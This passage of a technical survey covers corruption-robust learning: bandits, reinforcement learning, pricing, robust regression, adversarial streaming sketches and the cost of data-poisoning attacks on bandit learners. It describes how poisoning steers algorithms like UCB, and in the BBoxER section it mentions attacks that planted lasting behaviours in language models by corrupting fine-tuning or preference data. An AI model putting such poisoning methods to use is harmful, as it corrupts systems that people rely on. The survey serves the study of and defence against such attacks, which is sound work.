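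The gap between corrupted rewards and corrupted transitions is far greater when the adversary has no limit on its corruption. With fixed transitions, algorithms keep regret near √T over T episodes even when an adversary chooses every reward. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) restates the known result that when the adversary also chooses every transition, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H T}$ for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. This rate applies when the competing policies may use everything that has happened in the episode. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, the bound is vacuous for about the first 10¹⁷ episodes, so reinforcement learning has no practical equivalent of Exp3.

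Methods like follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) fail because they optimize over the probability that a policy visits each state. The adversary can alter a single transition to send the same policy to different states in different episodes, so past episodes no longer indicate which states the policy will visit.

### From a multiplied cost to an added one

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first useful guarantee for corrupted transitions under bandit feedback. It adapted the layered bandit algorithm of 2018, in which slow layers are exposed to little of the attack and correct the fast ones. Plain elimination doesn't work here, because trying the remaining actions evenly rarely reaches valuable states. If only one sequence of 20 two-way choices leads to a valuable state, a learner that chooses evenly finds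 it about once in a million episodes. Each layer therefore plans optimistically, but only with actions that the slower layers have not ruled out.

A slow layer might also never visit the states where a fast layer makes its mistakes. To prevent this, the algorithm sometimes switches layers mid-episode. At each step, a layer k levels slower takes over with probability roughly 2^(−k)/H, starting from the state the fast layer has reached.

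With C as the number of corrupted episodes, the worst-case regret is of order

$$C\sqrt{SAT} + SAC^2 + S^2AC,$$

leaving out logarithms and powers of H. For the ten states and five actions above, a million episodes and C = 100, this is about 1.26 million, more than the maximum possible regret of a million.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made corruption an added term in the regret bound. Its exploration routine estimates the value of every policy in a given set to within ε + Cε², where C combines the corruption of rewards and transitions. The Cε² term corresponds to the C/n in a bandit learner's confidence intervals, because corruption would cause the same error in an average over about 1/ε² episodes. The algorithm doesn't need to know the budget, but its regret is of order √T + C². In the same year, Wu and colleagues reduced C² to C for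 learners that know the budget. Wei and colleagues removed that requirement for weak adversaries by running copies with different guesses of the budget, also with regret of order √T + C. With the dependence on states and actions included, the bound is √(SAT) + SAC + S²A, or about 12,600 in the example, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

If the best policy beats the second-best by Δ, Wei and colleagues can replace √T with 1/Δ when that is smaller. This helps less often than it does in bandits, because two policies may differ only in a state that the learner rarely visits, which makes Δ tiny. It is an open question whether a finer measure based on the gaps between individual actions can replace Δ while C remains an added term.

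### When there are too many states to list

A robot that navigates by camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has to generalize from one state to another. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* extends the weighted regression of He and colleagues to this case. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each past visit to a step, it adds the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state. It then fits a function to these sums, giving less weight to uncertain observations.

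For linear rewards, the uncertainty of an observation came from a matrix. For a general class of functions, the algorithm asks how far two functions that nearly agree on the past data can still disagree about the new observation. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each one is still uncertain in this sense, given those before it. It is about d for linear functions of d features and of order d² for quadratic ones. If D is the sum of these dimensions over the H steps and N is the effective number of functions, the regret is of order

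$$\sqrt{THD\log N} + DC.$$

The budget again counts false transitions and rewards by their effect on action values, and the adversary may be strong. For linear functions with d = 10, ten steps, a million episodes and C = 1,000, the bound's two terms are about 316,000 and 100,000. The only earlier bound for linear functions with C as an added term, from Wei and colleagues, exceeds 300 million with the same values. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, obtained regret of order √T + C for learners that estimate the transition probabilities directly.

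These results assume that the class contains the outcome of every backward step on clean data. Any misfit counts as corruption, and its size is hard to check for a large neural network.

Weighted regression also has to give the algorithm an uncertainty for every observation, which standard regression software doesn't provide. *Taming the Monster Every Context* uses such software as a black box, for contextual bandits only, and calls it about log T times in total. If the adversary corrupts C rounds, regret is of order

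$$\sqrt{TD(C + \log N)},$$

where D is now the number of arms, or the number of features if rewards are linear. In this bound C multiplies T inside the root. With ten arms, a million rounds and log N = 10, regret rises from 10,000 on clean data to about 100,000 for C = 1,000. A batch of n observations with C false ones can raise the average squared error by C/n, and the regret per round is proportional to the square root of that error. The guarantee also needs contexts that arrive independently from one distribution, apart from the corrupted rounds.

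### When the same step is always under attack

If an adversary corrupts one step in every episode, C grows in proportion to T and every additive bound becomes useless. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a network with one vulnerable router. They drop the corruption budget and let the adversary fully control the transitions at k fixed steps.

The algorithm records what happened at the vulnerable steps and uses that record to choose later actions. The probability of reaching a state is then a sum of products of two factors. One describes what the adversary did in this episode, and the other describes how the stable steps respond. The learner optimizes over the second factor, the only one that stays the same from episode to episode.

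If the k steps are consecutive, regret is of order $\sqrt{T(SA)^{k+1}}$ in the units used above. With ten states and five actions, this comes to 50,000 for one vulnerable step and about 354,000 for two. For three it exceeds the maximum possible regret. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

A budget is also unsuitable when a fixed share of the rewards is false, because the number of false rewards grows without limit. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) therefore studies how accurately a learner can still estimate the action values when each reward has a fixed probability ε of being replaced by an adversary, as in Huber's model of contaminated data.

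### Prices and one-bit answers

In the pricing problem behind Castiglioni and Stradi's lower bound, the seller sees only whether each buyer accepts the price, and all buyers have the same valuation. In contextual pricing, the valuation is ⟨θ, u⟩, where u is a vector of d known features of the product and the buyer, and θ is an unknown vector.

On clean data, the natural method is to keep the set of all θ that fit the answers so far and cut it roughly in half with each price. One false answer ruins this method. Suppose the valuation is always 0.6. The seller posts 0.5, makes a sale and concludes that the valuation lies between 0.5 and 1. It then posts 0.75, and the adversary reports a sale that never happened. The seller now considers only prices of 0.75 or more, so nobody buys and it loses 0.6 in every round. A corruption budget of 1 therefore causes regret of about 600,000 over a million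 rounds. A seller with a single product might notice that sales have stopped and restart the search. With changing features, the seller can't tell from later answers which cut was false, and there are too many possible combinations of false cuts to check.

Researchers first solved an easier problem, contextual search, in which the loss is the distance between the guess and the true value. According to *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret*, Krishnamurthy, Lykouris, Podimata and Schapire obtained regret of order d³ log³ T + C log² T in 2021, and Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider reduced this to d log T + C. Neither algorithm requires C as an input. For d = 10, C = 1,000 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first bound is about 2.8 million and the second about 1,140.

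The improvement came from never discarding a candidate, much as weighted majority improved on halving:

1. Spread a total weight of 1 evenly over all possible vectors θ.
2. For the current features, guess a value that leaves equal weight on both sides, not counting a very narrow window around the guess.
3. Multiply the weight on the side that the answer supports by 3/2 and the weight on the other side by 1/2.

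The total weight stays at 1 because the two sides are equally heavy. When the guess is far from the true value, a correct answer multiplies the weight near θ by 3/2 and a false one halves it, so two correct answers more than make up for a false one. The weight near θ can't exceed 1, so the number of bad guesses is at most of order C + d log T.

This is not enough for pricing, because a price slightly below the valuation loses little revenue but one slightly above it loses the whole sale, and guesses at the median keep falling both above and below it. Castiglioni and Stradi therefore added a second stage, in which the seller stores test prices in separate evidence sets. If the current features are nearly a combination of features already in a set, the same combination of the stored prices estimates the valuation with a small margin of error. When every set can produce such an estimate, the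 seller posts the median of their lower limits. With 2C + 1 sets and at most C false entries, most sets are correct, so this price is never above the valuation and at most 1/(4T) below it.

The seller can't tell which test prices were close to the valuation, so it stores them all. Those that were far off act like additional corruption. There are order C + d log T of them, which means that the seller needs about that many sets, and each set takes order d entries to fill. The resulting regret is of order

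$$dC + d^2\log T.$$

This is the first bound for contextual pricing in which C does not multiply a function of T. The best earlier bound was dC log log T. In the example, the new bound is about 11,400 and the old one about 26,000, but the old one is smaller when the budget C is below about 85. Separating C from T therefore settles a theoretical question more than it changes the size of the bound. When the seller doesn't know C, the bound grows by d log² T and requires the adversary to decide whether to attack a round before the seller draws its price.

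All of this assumes that the features determine the valuation exactly. Real buyers with the same features have different valuations, and every answer that departs from the formula counts toward the corruption budget C. If 1% of a million buyers give such answers, C is 10,000 before anyone attacks, and with d = 10, dC is 100,000.

### Learning from an expert's choices

Online inverse optimization replaces the yes-or-no answer with a choice from a menu. In an example from *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, a medical resident recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chooses. The physician picks the option x with the highest value of ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a hidden vector of priorities. A round is corrupted when the physician's choice scores lower under w than the resident's recommendation, and C is the sum of these shortfalls.

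The learner keeps an estimate of w and moves it towards the difference between the physician's choice and its own. It takes large steps in directions about which it has learned little and small ones elsewhere. For the underlying search problem, with w at most R from the origin, the regret is at most

$$14dR + 6C$$

however long the game lasts. For d = 10, R = 1 and C = 1,000, that is 6,140. (The resident's regret can be twice as large.) An AI system at Google found the main theorem, for uncorrupted choices, from a single prompt.

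The bound doesn't grow with T because the steps shrink so fast that the estimate can move only a limited distance in total. This is also why the learner needs an upper limit on C. If false choices push the estimate too far for its remaining steps to bring it back, the learner will lose a constant amount in every round, even after the attack stops. Mirror descent recovered slowly from an early attack for a similar reason, but this learner never recovers. The contextual search algorithms don't need a limit on C, but their regret includes a log T. Whether an algorithm can avoid both the limit and the log T is an open question.

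### Comparisons with flipped answers

Dueling bandits model people who compare two restaurants or two chatbot replies and, unlike the physician in this model, often make honest mistakes. The learner shows two options i and j, and the user prefers i with probability σ(⟨θ, x_i − x_j⟩), where σ is the logistic function and ⟨θ, x_i⟩ is the quality of option i. If the qualities differ by 1, the better option has a 73% chance of being preferred. Regret is the average shortfall in quality of the two options against the best one. An adversary may flip up to C of the answers after seeing the pair.

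The weighting of He and colleagues also works for comparisons if the learner treats each one as an observation with features z = x_i − x_j and fits θ by logistic regression. With the same weights as for linear rewards, the confidence radius β needs to grow only by a factor of κ, where 1/κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The learner then shows the pair with the highest value of ⟨θ̂, x_i + x_j⟩ + βu(z), where θ̂ is the estimate and u(z) is the uncertainty about the comparison. Pairing either option with the best one would have scored no higher, so the two options fall short of the best by at most βu(z) on average. Adding up the uncertainties as before gives a regret of order κ(d√T + dC), ignoring logarithmic factors.

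If options differ in quality by at most 2, κ is about 9.5. With d = 10, C = 1,000 and a million comparisons, each term is about 95,000.

Real preference data can violate nearly every assumption in this argument. There must be a single θ for everyone, so a group of users with different tastes counts as corruption. The features must be known, and preferences must never run in a circle from A to B to C and back to A. The learner must also choose each pair, which it can't do with an existing dataset. If 1% of a million answers come from careless or hostile raters, the corruption term alone is about 950,000, almost half the maximum possible regret.

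### Training a language model by majority vote

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, proved a guarantee for language models that needs neither features nor a model of taste. Their method, BBoxER, adjusts a small part of an already trained model. In each of b iterations, it proposes a change, collects s votes on which of two versions is better, and keeps only the result of the majority vote. The final model depends on the votes through these b results and nothing else. If an adversary alters up to m votes per iteration, the final model changes with probability at most

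$$\frac{b\,(2m+1)}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

The bound holds because m altered votes can change the result only when it is within m votes of a tie, which is rare with many independent voters. The bound's constant seems slightly too small. When users are evenly split and the adversary can push either way after seeing the votes, it can change a single result with probability about 4m/√(2πs), almost twice the bound if m is large.

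Labiad and colleagues tested BBoxER with a few hundred model evaluations, mainly on mathematics benchmarks. For 300 iterations with one altered vote in each, the guarantee needs about 52 million votes per iteration to keep the bound below 5%. Most comparisons are safer than this suggests. If 51% of a million users prefer one version, an adversary has to change about 10,000 votes to reverse the result. The bound requires so many votes because it treats every comparison as a near-tie, where the two versions are about equally popular anyway.

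The votes must also be independent, which excludes users who copy one another or follow a campaign. The theorem tolerates a number of altered votes that grows only with √s, so it can't cover an adversary that controls a fixed share of the votes. Labiad and colleagues cite attacks that planted lasting behaviours in language models by corrupting 1–5% of the fine-tuning or preference data. At 1% of the votes and 300 iterations, their bound exceeds 1 for any number of voters.

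## Do the guarantees extend to data streams?

A bound proportional to the corruption budget C is of little use when an adversary controls a fixed share of the data throughout a stream. An adversary can also mislead an algorithm without inserting any false data, by watching its answers and choosing the next items accordingly. C is then zero, and a budget guarantee gives no protection. Researchers call an algorithm "robust" if it withstands either problem, but the defences against the two have little in common.

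### Why a fixed share of false data leaves a permanent error

In Huber contamination, an adversary gains control of each observation independently with probability η and can replace it with any value. Suppose η is 1% and a sensor measures a constant temperature with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The distributions of genuine readings at 20 degrees and at 20.025 degrees differ in about 1% of their area. The adversary can use the 1% of readings it controls to fill in the difference, so that both temperatures produce the same distribution of data. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.0125 degrees in one of the two cases, however many readings there are.

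In general, the unavoidable error is of order ησ. Kearns and Li's limit for malicious noise comes from the same kind of argument.

### Regression when the false rounds are random

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) asked in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* whether an online learner can get close to this limit. In each round the learner sees a vector x of d features and tries to predict ⟨w*, x⟩, where w* is unknown. It then sees the true value plus noise of standard deviation σ or, with probability η, a value chosen by an adversary. Its error is the sum of squared differences between its predictions and the true values. The vector x has length at most 1 and w* has length at most R, so the true values lie between −R and R. The adversary may also choose x and may react to the learner's past predictions.

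The hard case is when R is much larger than σ, as when electricity demand varies by thousands of megawatts but a good forecast is accurate to within ten. Standard methods then have errors that grow with R. Least squares is sensitive to outliers, and the usual remedy is a loss that grows more slowly, such as the absolute error or the Huber loss. Chen and colleagues proved that no convex loss solves the problem. In their example, after rescaling, σ is 1, nearly all inputs are 1, a share η/(10R) of them are −R, and the true slope is 0. The adversary puts extreme responses on the common inputs, which shifts the fitted slope by at least η/2. This barely changes predictions on the common inputs but shifts those on the rare inputs by at least ηR/2, so the average squared error is at least η³R/40. For η = 1% and R = 100,000 this is 0.0025, whereas the unavoidable error is of order η², or 0.0001.

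Their own method assigns each observation a weight between 0 and 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Fit w by least squares to the weighted data.
2. Choose new weights that make the fit as good as possible. The weights must keep nearly a share 1 − η of the data overall, and also of the data's spread in every direction of the feature space.

The condition on directions prevents the method from discarding a rare but informative group of inputs merely because those inputs fit badly. The uncorrupted observations satisfy this condition because random corruption removes about the same share of the data in every direction.

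The two steps work for η below 1/3. If a third of the responses follow a different linear rule, the method can settle on that rule instead of the true one. A relaxation of the same problem that takes more computation works for any η below 1/2. At 1/2 the task is impossible, because half of the data could follow one rule and half another, with no way to tell which is genuine.

To predict online, the learner keeps one vector w for a long stretch and periodically runs the robust fit on the data from that stretch. If the two disagree too much, it rules out a whole region of candidates around w and moves to a new one. This resembles the halving algorithm, but each cut relies on thousands of observations, so a few false ones can't eliminate w*. The sum of squared errors is of order

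$$\sigma^2\eta^2\log(1/\eta)\,T$$

plus terms that depend on R and d but grow more slowly than T. The main term matches the lower limit up to the logarithm.

However, the slower-growing terms together exceed the main term for a long time. With d = 10, η = 1%, R = σ = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the main term is about 460 and the others total about 400,000. The main term exceeds the others only after about 10¹⁷ rounds.

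A known reduction turns the regression method into one for contextual bandits with K arms, with clean regret of order ση√(K log(1/η))·T plus terms that grow more slowly with T. An adversary with a budget of C = 10,000 could corrupt 10,000 of a million rounds, so η = 0.01. With ten arms and σ = 0.1, the main term is then about 6,800, while He and colleagues' bound of order dC would be 100,000 for d = 10. But here, too, the slower-growing terms exceed the maximum possible regret over a million rounds.

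### What random timing is worth

The adversary in these results may see everything but can act only in randomly selected rounds. Chen and colleagues showed that their guarantee fails if the adversary can choose its rounds, as the budget model allows. Suppose 99% of inputs are 0 and 1% are 1, and w* is either R or −R. Only the inputs of 1 carry any information, so an adversary that may corrupt 1% of the rounds can falsify the responses to all of them. The average squared error is then of order ηR², or CR² in total if C counts the false responses. Corruption still adds a term proportional to C, as in the bandit bounds, but each false response adds an error set by the full range of the data. The guarantee also fails if the adversary acts in random rounds but may alter the inputs as well, because it can turn uninformative inputs into misleading ones.

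The choice of rounds matters even more when the target moves. In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) studied a hidden state, such as a vehicle's position, that changes by a known linear rule plus random noise. The learner receives one noisy measurement per step. The Kalman filter gives the best possible estimate when the noise is normally distributed, but a single false measurement can make that estimate wrong by any amount.

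Discarding measurements above a fixed cut-off is not enough when the state follows a random walk. If the state moves by about 1 per step, it is typically 1,000 from its starting point after a million steps. The cut-off must therefore allow measurements of that size, and an adversary can send false ones just below it. If a share η of the measurements are false in this way, the mean squared error is of order ηT, where T is the number of steps. For η = 1% and a million steps, that is 10,000. A fixed cut-off works reasonably well if the system keeps pulling the state back towards a centre.

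To track a drifting state, Chen and colleagues search for a whole trajectory while deciding which measurements to trust. The trajectory must obey the rule of motion, and the distrusted measurements may hold only about a share η of the information in any stretch of time. They prove that an error in the estimated state halves from one stretch to the next, apart from noise. For online use, their method removes measurements far from this trajectory and runs an ordinary Kalman filter on the rest.

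The benchmark is a Kalman filter given the locations of the false measurements, because even clean data would not reveal the true path exactly. When the method can use the whole record, its excess error over this benchmark is of order η log(1/η) log log T for a fixed system. In the online version, log T replaces log log T.

If the adversary can choose when to falsify measurements, no method can come close to this. Suppose that, in the random walk, it waits until the last 20,000 of a million steps and then falsifies a random half of the measurements so that they follow an independent second walk. The learner sees two equally plausible paths and can't tell which is real. The mean squared error over the whole stream is at least about 50, compared with about 0.6 for the Kalman filter on clean data. If C is the number of false measurements, the squared errors add up to about C²/2. Even the absolute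 errors add up to order C^(3/2), so no bound proportional to C can hold for a state that drifts in this way.

### Estimating many quantities in little memory

Streaming data may not fit in memory, a restriction that bandit theory mostly ignores. In *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) studied how to estimate the mean of d quantities under a somewhat stronger form of Huber contamination. Earlier efficient methods stored the entire dataset, which takes memory of at least order d². Their method reads each observation once, uses memory of order d up to logarithmic factors, and has nearly the best possible error. For 10,000 quantities, this reduces storage from at least 100 million numbers to about 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The same approach gives low-memory versions of robust regression and covariance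 estimation.

### How true data can defeat a streaming algorithm

Other streaming algorithms answer questions about the stream itself, such as how many different visitors a website has had. They often use a sketch, a small summary that depends on random choices. The sketch's usual guarantee assumes that the stream doesn't depend on those choices. An adversary that sees the answers can break this assumption using only genuine items.

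Take the second moment, which is the sum of the squares of the items' frequencies and helps databases predict the size of certain queries. The classic sketch of Alon, Matias and Szegedy gives each item a random sign, +1 or −1. In its simplest form it keeps one counter, adds the item's sign whenever the item arrives, and reports the square of the counter. On average this equals the second moment. An attack goes as follows:

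1. The adversary sends item 1 ten times. The counter is at 10 or −10, and the answer of 100 is correct.
2. It sends item 2 once. The correct answer is now 101, but the sketch reports 121 if the two items have the same sign and 81 if they have opposite signs.
3. If the report is 81, the adversary sends item 2 nine more times. The counter returns to zero and the sketch reports 0, although the second moment is 200.
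4. If the report is 121, the adversary tries items 3, 4 and so on until the answer falls, then sends that item until the counter is zero.

Half of the items have the opposite sign, so the adversary needs two tries on average. Practical versions combine many counters, which makes each answer less revealing, but *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) showed that this sketch remains vulnerable. The adversary doesn't need to be malicious, since someone who updates a database after looking at its answers also creates a stream that depends on the sketch's random choices.

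A deterministic algorithm has no random choices to leak, but every deterministic algorithm for the second moment or for counting distinct items needs memory proportional to n, the number of possible items.

### Switching sketches before they leak

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues found a general repair for streams in which items only arrive and never leave. It relies on the fact that an approximate count rarely needs to change. If answers may be off by 10%, a count that rises from one to a million needs only about 145 different answers. The flip number λ is the greatest number of times that the true value can change by the permitted factor. Sketch switching works like this:

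1. Start λ copies of the sketch with independent random choices, and feed every item to all of them.
2. Take the answer from one copy and round it, so that small changes don't show.
3. When the rounded answer changes, publish the new one and use the next copy from then on.

While the answer stays the same, the adversary learns nothing it can use to choose its next items. When a copy changes the answer, the adversary learns something about that copy, so the algorithm stops using it. The method needs λ times the memory of an ordinary sketch. For counting distinct items, a refinement reduces this factor to order (1/α) log(1/α), where α is the permitted error. For an error of 10%, that is about 23, ignoring constant factors.

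Protection requires more memory as the flip number grows, much as a larger C weakens the accuracy guarantees in the bandit bounds. But the flip number limits how often the correct answer changes, not how much the adversary may do.

Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, found a way to use copies of a streaming algorithm more than once. Differential privacy normally protects people in a database by adding enough noise to each answer that no single person's record affects it much. Here it protects the copies' random choices. Their method publishes a noisy median of all the copies' estimates and computes a new one only when about half of the estimates disagree with the current answer, so the answers reveal very little about any one copy.

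The number of copies grows with √λ instead of λ, apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors cancel the benefit when λ is small. With λ = 145, a million items and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 530 copies instead of 145, ignoring constant factors. With λ = 1,000,000, it gives about 44,000 instead of a million.

### Streams with deletions

The flip number λ can be large when items can also leave the stream, because the true value can then rise and fall repeatedly. In a long stream, even √λ may exceed n, the memory needed to store every frequency exactly. Nearly all algorithms for such streams are linear sketches, which multiply the vector of frequencies by a random matrix and store the result. An adversary can gradually work out the matrix from the answers and then send a combination of items that the matrix maps to zero. Any linear sketch that withstands this attack needs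 memory proportional to n, and many researchers conjectured that the same was true of every algorithm.

Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) refuted the conjecture in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. Their algorithm for estimating the second moment uses memory that is only polynomial in log n, for a fixed accuracy and streams of length at most polynomial in n. A linear sketch draws all its random numbers at the start, so the adversary has the whole stream to discover them. The new algorithm starts fresh sketches during the stream.

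The difficulty is that a fresh sketch has not seen the earlier part of the stream. Let z be the vector of frequencies before it started and q the change since then. The second moment is

$$\|z+q\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \|q\|^2 + 2\langle z,q\rangle,$$

and separate sketches can estimate the first two terms but not the last. If z = (3, 4) and q = (4, −3), the last term is zero and the sum of the other two, 50, is correct. If q = (−3, −4), the items have all been deleted and the correct answer is 0, but the sum is still 50.

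An error of this kind gives information about z, because it occurs only when q points largely along z or directly against it. The algorithm checks each estimate using an old sketch, which has processed the whole stream. After an error, it adds a multiple of q to a running guess z′ of the earlier frequencies, and from then on it estimates ‖z − z′‖² + ‖z′ + q‖². In the example, z′ becomes (3, 4) and the estimate becomes 0. Each error improves the guess, so only a limited number of errors can occur, and the old sketch's answers influence what the adversary sees only that many times.

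The method also finds the most frequent items in similarly little memory. The result is weaker for other quantities, including the number of distinct items. The memory needed is on the order of n^(1/c) times that of an ordinary sketch, for any constant c above 1, and the answer may be off by a constant factor that grows exponentially with c.

### When a random sample stays representative

An algorithm can also store a random sample of the stream instead of a sketch. In *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling*, Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues (2021) point out that sampling is often safer because it makes a new random choice for every item, which an adversary can't predict even if it knows all the earlier choices. They prove that several existing sampling methods for regression and clustering withstand adaptive streams without any changes.

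Fresh randomness does not protect every statistic, however. Suppose a sampler keeps one number in a hundred at random, and the adversary sees which ones. The adversary can make all later numbers larger than each number the sampler keeps and smaller than each one it skips. Every number in the sample is then smaller than every number outside it, so the sample's median is among the lowest 1% of the stream.

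The attack requires room for ever finer distinctions, which the Littlestone dimension d measures. Alon and colleagues proved that a sample of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

items is enough, however long the stream. With probability 1 − δ, it gives the share of the stream in every set of a class to within ε. For "all numbers up to x", d is infinite, as it is for threshold rules, unless the numbers have limited precision. For 64-bit numbers d is 64, so about 27,000 items suffice for an error of 5 percentage points and a failure rate of 1%, before constants. The classes that a sample of fixed size can represent are exactly those that an online learner can learn. Alon and colleagues derived their √(dT) regret bound for false labels from this sampling result.

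### Experts when memory is short

A learner that follows expert advice in limited memory has to handle both false labels and leaked random choices. Weighted majority resists adaptive adversaries, but it stores a weight for each of the n experts. Woodruff, Zhang and Zhou (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for Learning with Experts*, analysed a deterministic method that stores only k experts at a time. It predicts with the majority of the current pool, removes every expert that errs, and takes the next k experts when the pool is empty. After the last expert, it starts again from the first.

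A false label can lead this method to make many mistakes, because it can remove the best expert, which doesn't return until the method has gone through all the other pools. With a million experts and pools of 10,000, the method can go through 100 pools and make up to 14 mistakes in each, or 1,400 in total, compared with about 2.4 for weighted majority.

To keep the average regret per round at R over T rounds when the best of n experts makes M mistakes, the pool must have about nM/(RT) experts, up to logarithmic factors. Woodruff and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can achieve this regret with less memory. If one expert is always right and an adversary falsifies C labels, M equals C. The memory needed for a given regret therefore grows in proportion to C, until the learner has to store all n experts.

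A randomized learner could sample its pools, but an adaptive adversary may discover which experts it has sampled. Woodruff and colleagues again use differential privacy, combining about √T copies of a randomized algorithm through a private median. If M is at most R²T/(128 log² n), this takes memory of about n/(R√T), regardless of M. With a million experts, a million rounds and a target of R = 0.2, that limit allows the best expert only one mistake. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method uses less memory than the deterministic one only when M exceeds √T, which the limit allows for this target only with hundreds of billions of rounds.

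### Advance samples with k false items

Corruption does far less harm when it affects only advice that an algorithm receives before it starts. *Online Algorithms with a Sample* (Hebbar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which requests arrive one by one and each decision is final, such as connecting customers to a cable network. The algorithm first sees a random share p of the requests, but an adversary may have replaced any k requests in this sample. The measure of success is the competitive ratio, the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest possible cost in hindsight.

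The adversary can hide about k/p requests by replacing k items. With p = 1% and k = 100, it can pick a group of 10,000 customers, of whom about 100 are in the sample, and replace those 100 with dummies. The sample then contains no one from the group, so the algorithm has to serve the group as if it had no advice.

For the cable network (the Steiner tree problem), the best ratio is of order log(k/p), compared with log(1/p) for a genuine sample. In the example, 100 false items only double the ratio, from 4.6 to 9.2 before constants. To see why, suppose a round tour visits a million customers. A clean sample of 10,000 cuts the tour into arcs of about 100 customers, and connecting each new customer by the cheapest available link gives a ratio of about the logarithm of the arc's size.

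If the sample is in random order and contains 100 false items, about 100 genuine ones come before the first false one, and these still cut the tour into arcs of about 10,000. These early items are not perfectly random, because the adversary chooses what to replace after seeing the sample. Hebbar and colleagues proved that they are nearly random, except for about k/p requests that the adversary has hidden.

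Here k is a true corruption budget, but the guarantee depends on it logarithmically instead of through an added term. The requests themselves are all genuine, so for whatever the sample missed, the algorithm can fall back on a method that needs no advice. A bandit learner has no such fallback, because its only information about the arms is the feedback that an adversary falsifies.

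## How much must an attacker spend to poison a robust learner?

Every upper bound on regret also sets a minimum cost for an attack. Suppose a learner's clean regret is at most R + aC, where R is the bound on unaltered data and a is the most regret that one unit of corruption can add. To cause regret L, an attacker needs R + aC to be at least L, and therefore

$$C \ge \frac{L-R}{a}.$$

If the attacker wants the learner to pull a worse arm with gap Δ in almost every round, L is about ΔT. When R grows more slowly than T and a does not grow with T, the attacker's total corruption must grow in proportion to T.

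In the running example, L is 100,000. With the logarithmic rate of 1,243 for R, the attacker needs at least 98,757/a units of corruption. That is 98,757 units if a is 1, 9,876 if a is the number of arms, and 34 if a is 2,880, the constant in the proof for BARBAT. BARBAT's own R is so large that its theorem guarantees no minimum in a game of this length. Ruining ordinary arm elimination, which has no protection, took 265 units with two arms, so a bound can have the best possible order and still guarantee almost no resistance.

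Tsallis-INF has a much higher proven minimum. Against a weak adversary, its average regret on the observed rewards is at most about 7,700 in this game, and its clean regret can exceed that by at most 2C. With R = 7,700 and a = 2, the adversary needs at least 46,150 units to bring the average regret to 100,000. This is close to the amount actually needed. The adversary can make the best arm and a worse arm look alike by lowering the best arm's mean by 0.05 and raising the other's by 0.05. Only the largest change in a round counts, so doing this for the whole game uses 50,000 units, and slightly more makes the worse arm look better.

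The attacker's minimum budget grows more slowly with T if the bound contains a higher power of C. Wang and colleagues' bound for a strong adversary and a learner that doesn't know C has a corruption term of KC². In the example, this gives a minimum of 98 units, ignoring constants, and that minimum grows only as √T. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to show that a weak adversary needs a budget of order T to defeat BARBAR.

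### Steering a standard algorithm

Standard algorithms can be attacked with far less corruption. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* studies UCB and ε-greedy, which pulls the arm with the highest average reward except for occasional random pulls. It proves that a strong adversary can make either algorithm choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of T rounds, using total corruption of order log T. With ten arms and coin-flip rewards, one version of the UCB theorem bounds this total at about 1,730 units over a million rounds, with 95% certainty. Over a billion rounds the bound is about 2,310, although the damage is a thousand times as large.

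Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that an attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses. Their attack also requires total corruption of order log T, and it works against any learner whose regret without corruption is of order log T with high probability.

The attack needs so little corruption because a strong adversary alters rewards only when the learner pulls an arm other than the target. Once the target arm looks best, an efficient learner rarely pulls the others. A learner with lower clean regret can therefore be steered with less corruption, which is also why a learner that doesn't know C can't combine low clean regret with resistance to a strong adversary. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the result to algorithms for adversarial rewards. If their regret grows as $T^\alpha$, so does the corruption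 needed to steer them, which is of order √T for an algorithm such as Exp3.

The minimum corruption needed for a successful attack is known for some algorithms. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, proved that when each change to a reward can be any size, total corruption of order √(log T) is enough to attack UCB and Thompson sampling, and no attack succeeds with a lower order. Attacking ε-greedy takes total corruption of at least order log T. Rangi and colleagues proved that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, UCB's regret stays sublinear unless total corruption is at least of order log T. Their proof relies on UCB eventually pulling every arm at least log(T/2) times, or about 13 times in a million rounds, whatever rewards it sees.

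These attacks all need a strong adversary, so they don't contradict the minimum of 46,150 units for Tsallis-INF, which applies to a weak one.

### Lower bounds as attacks

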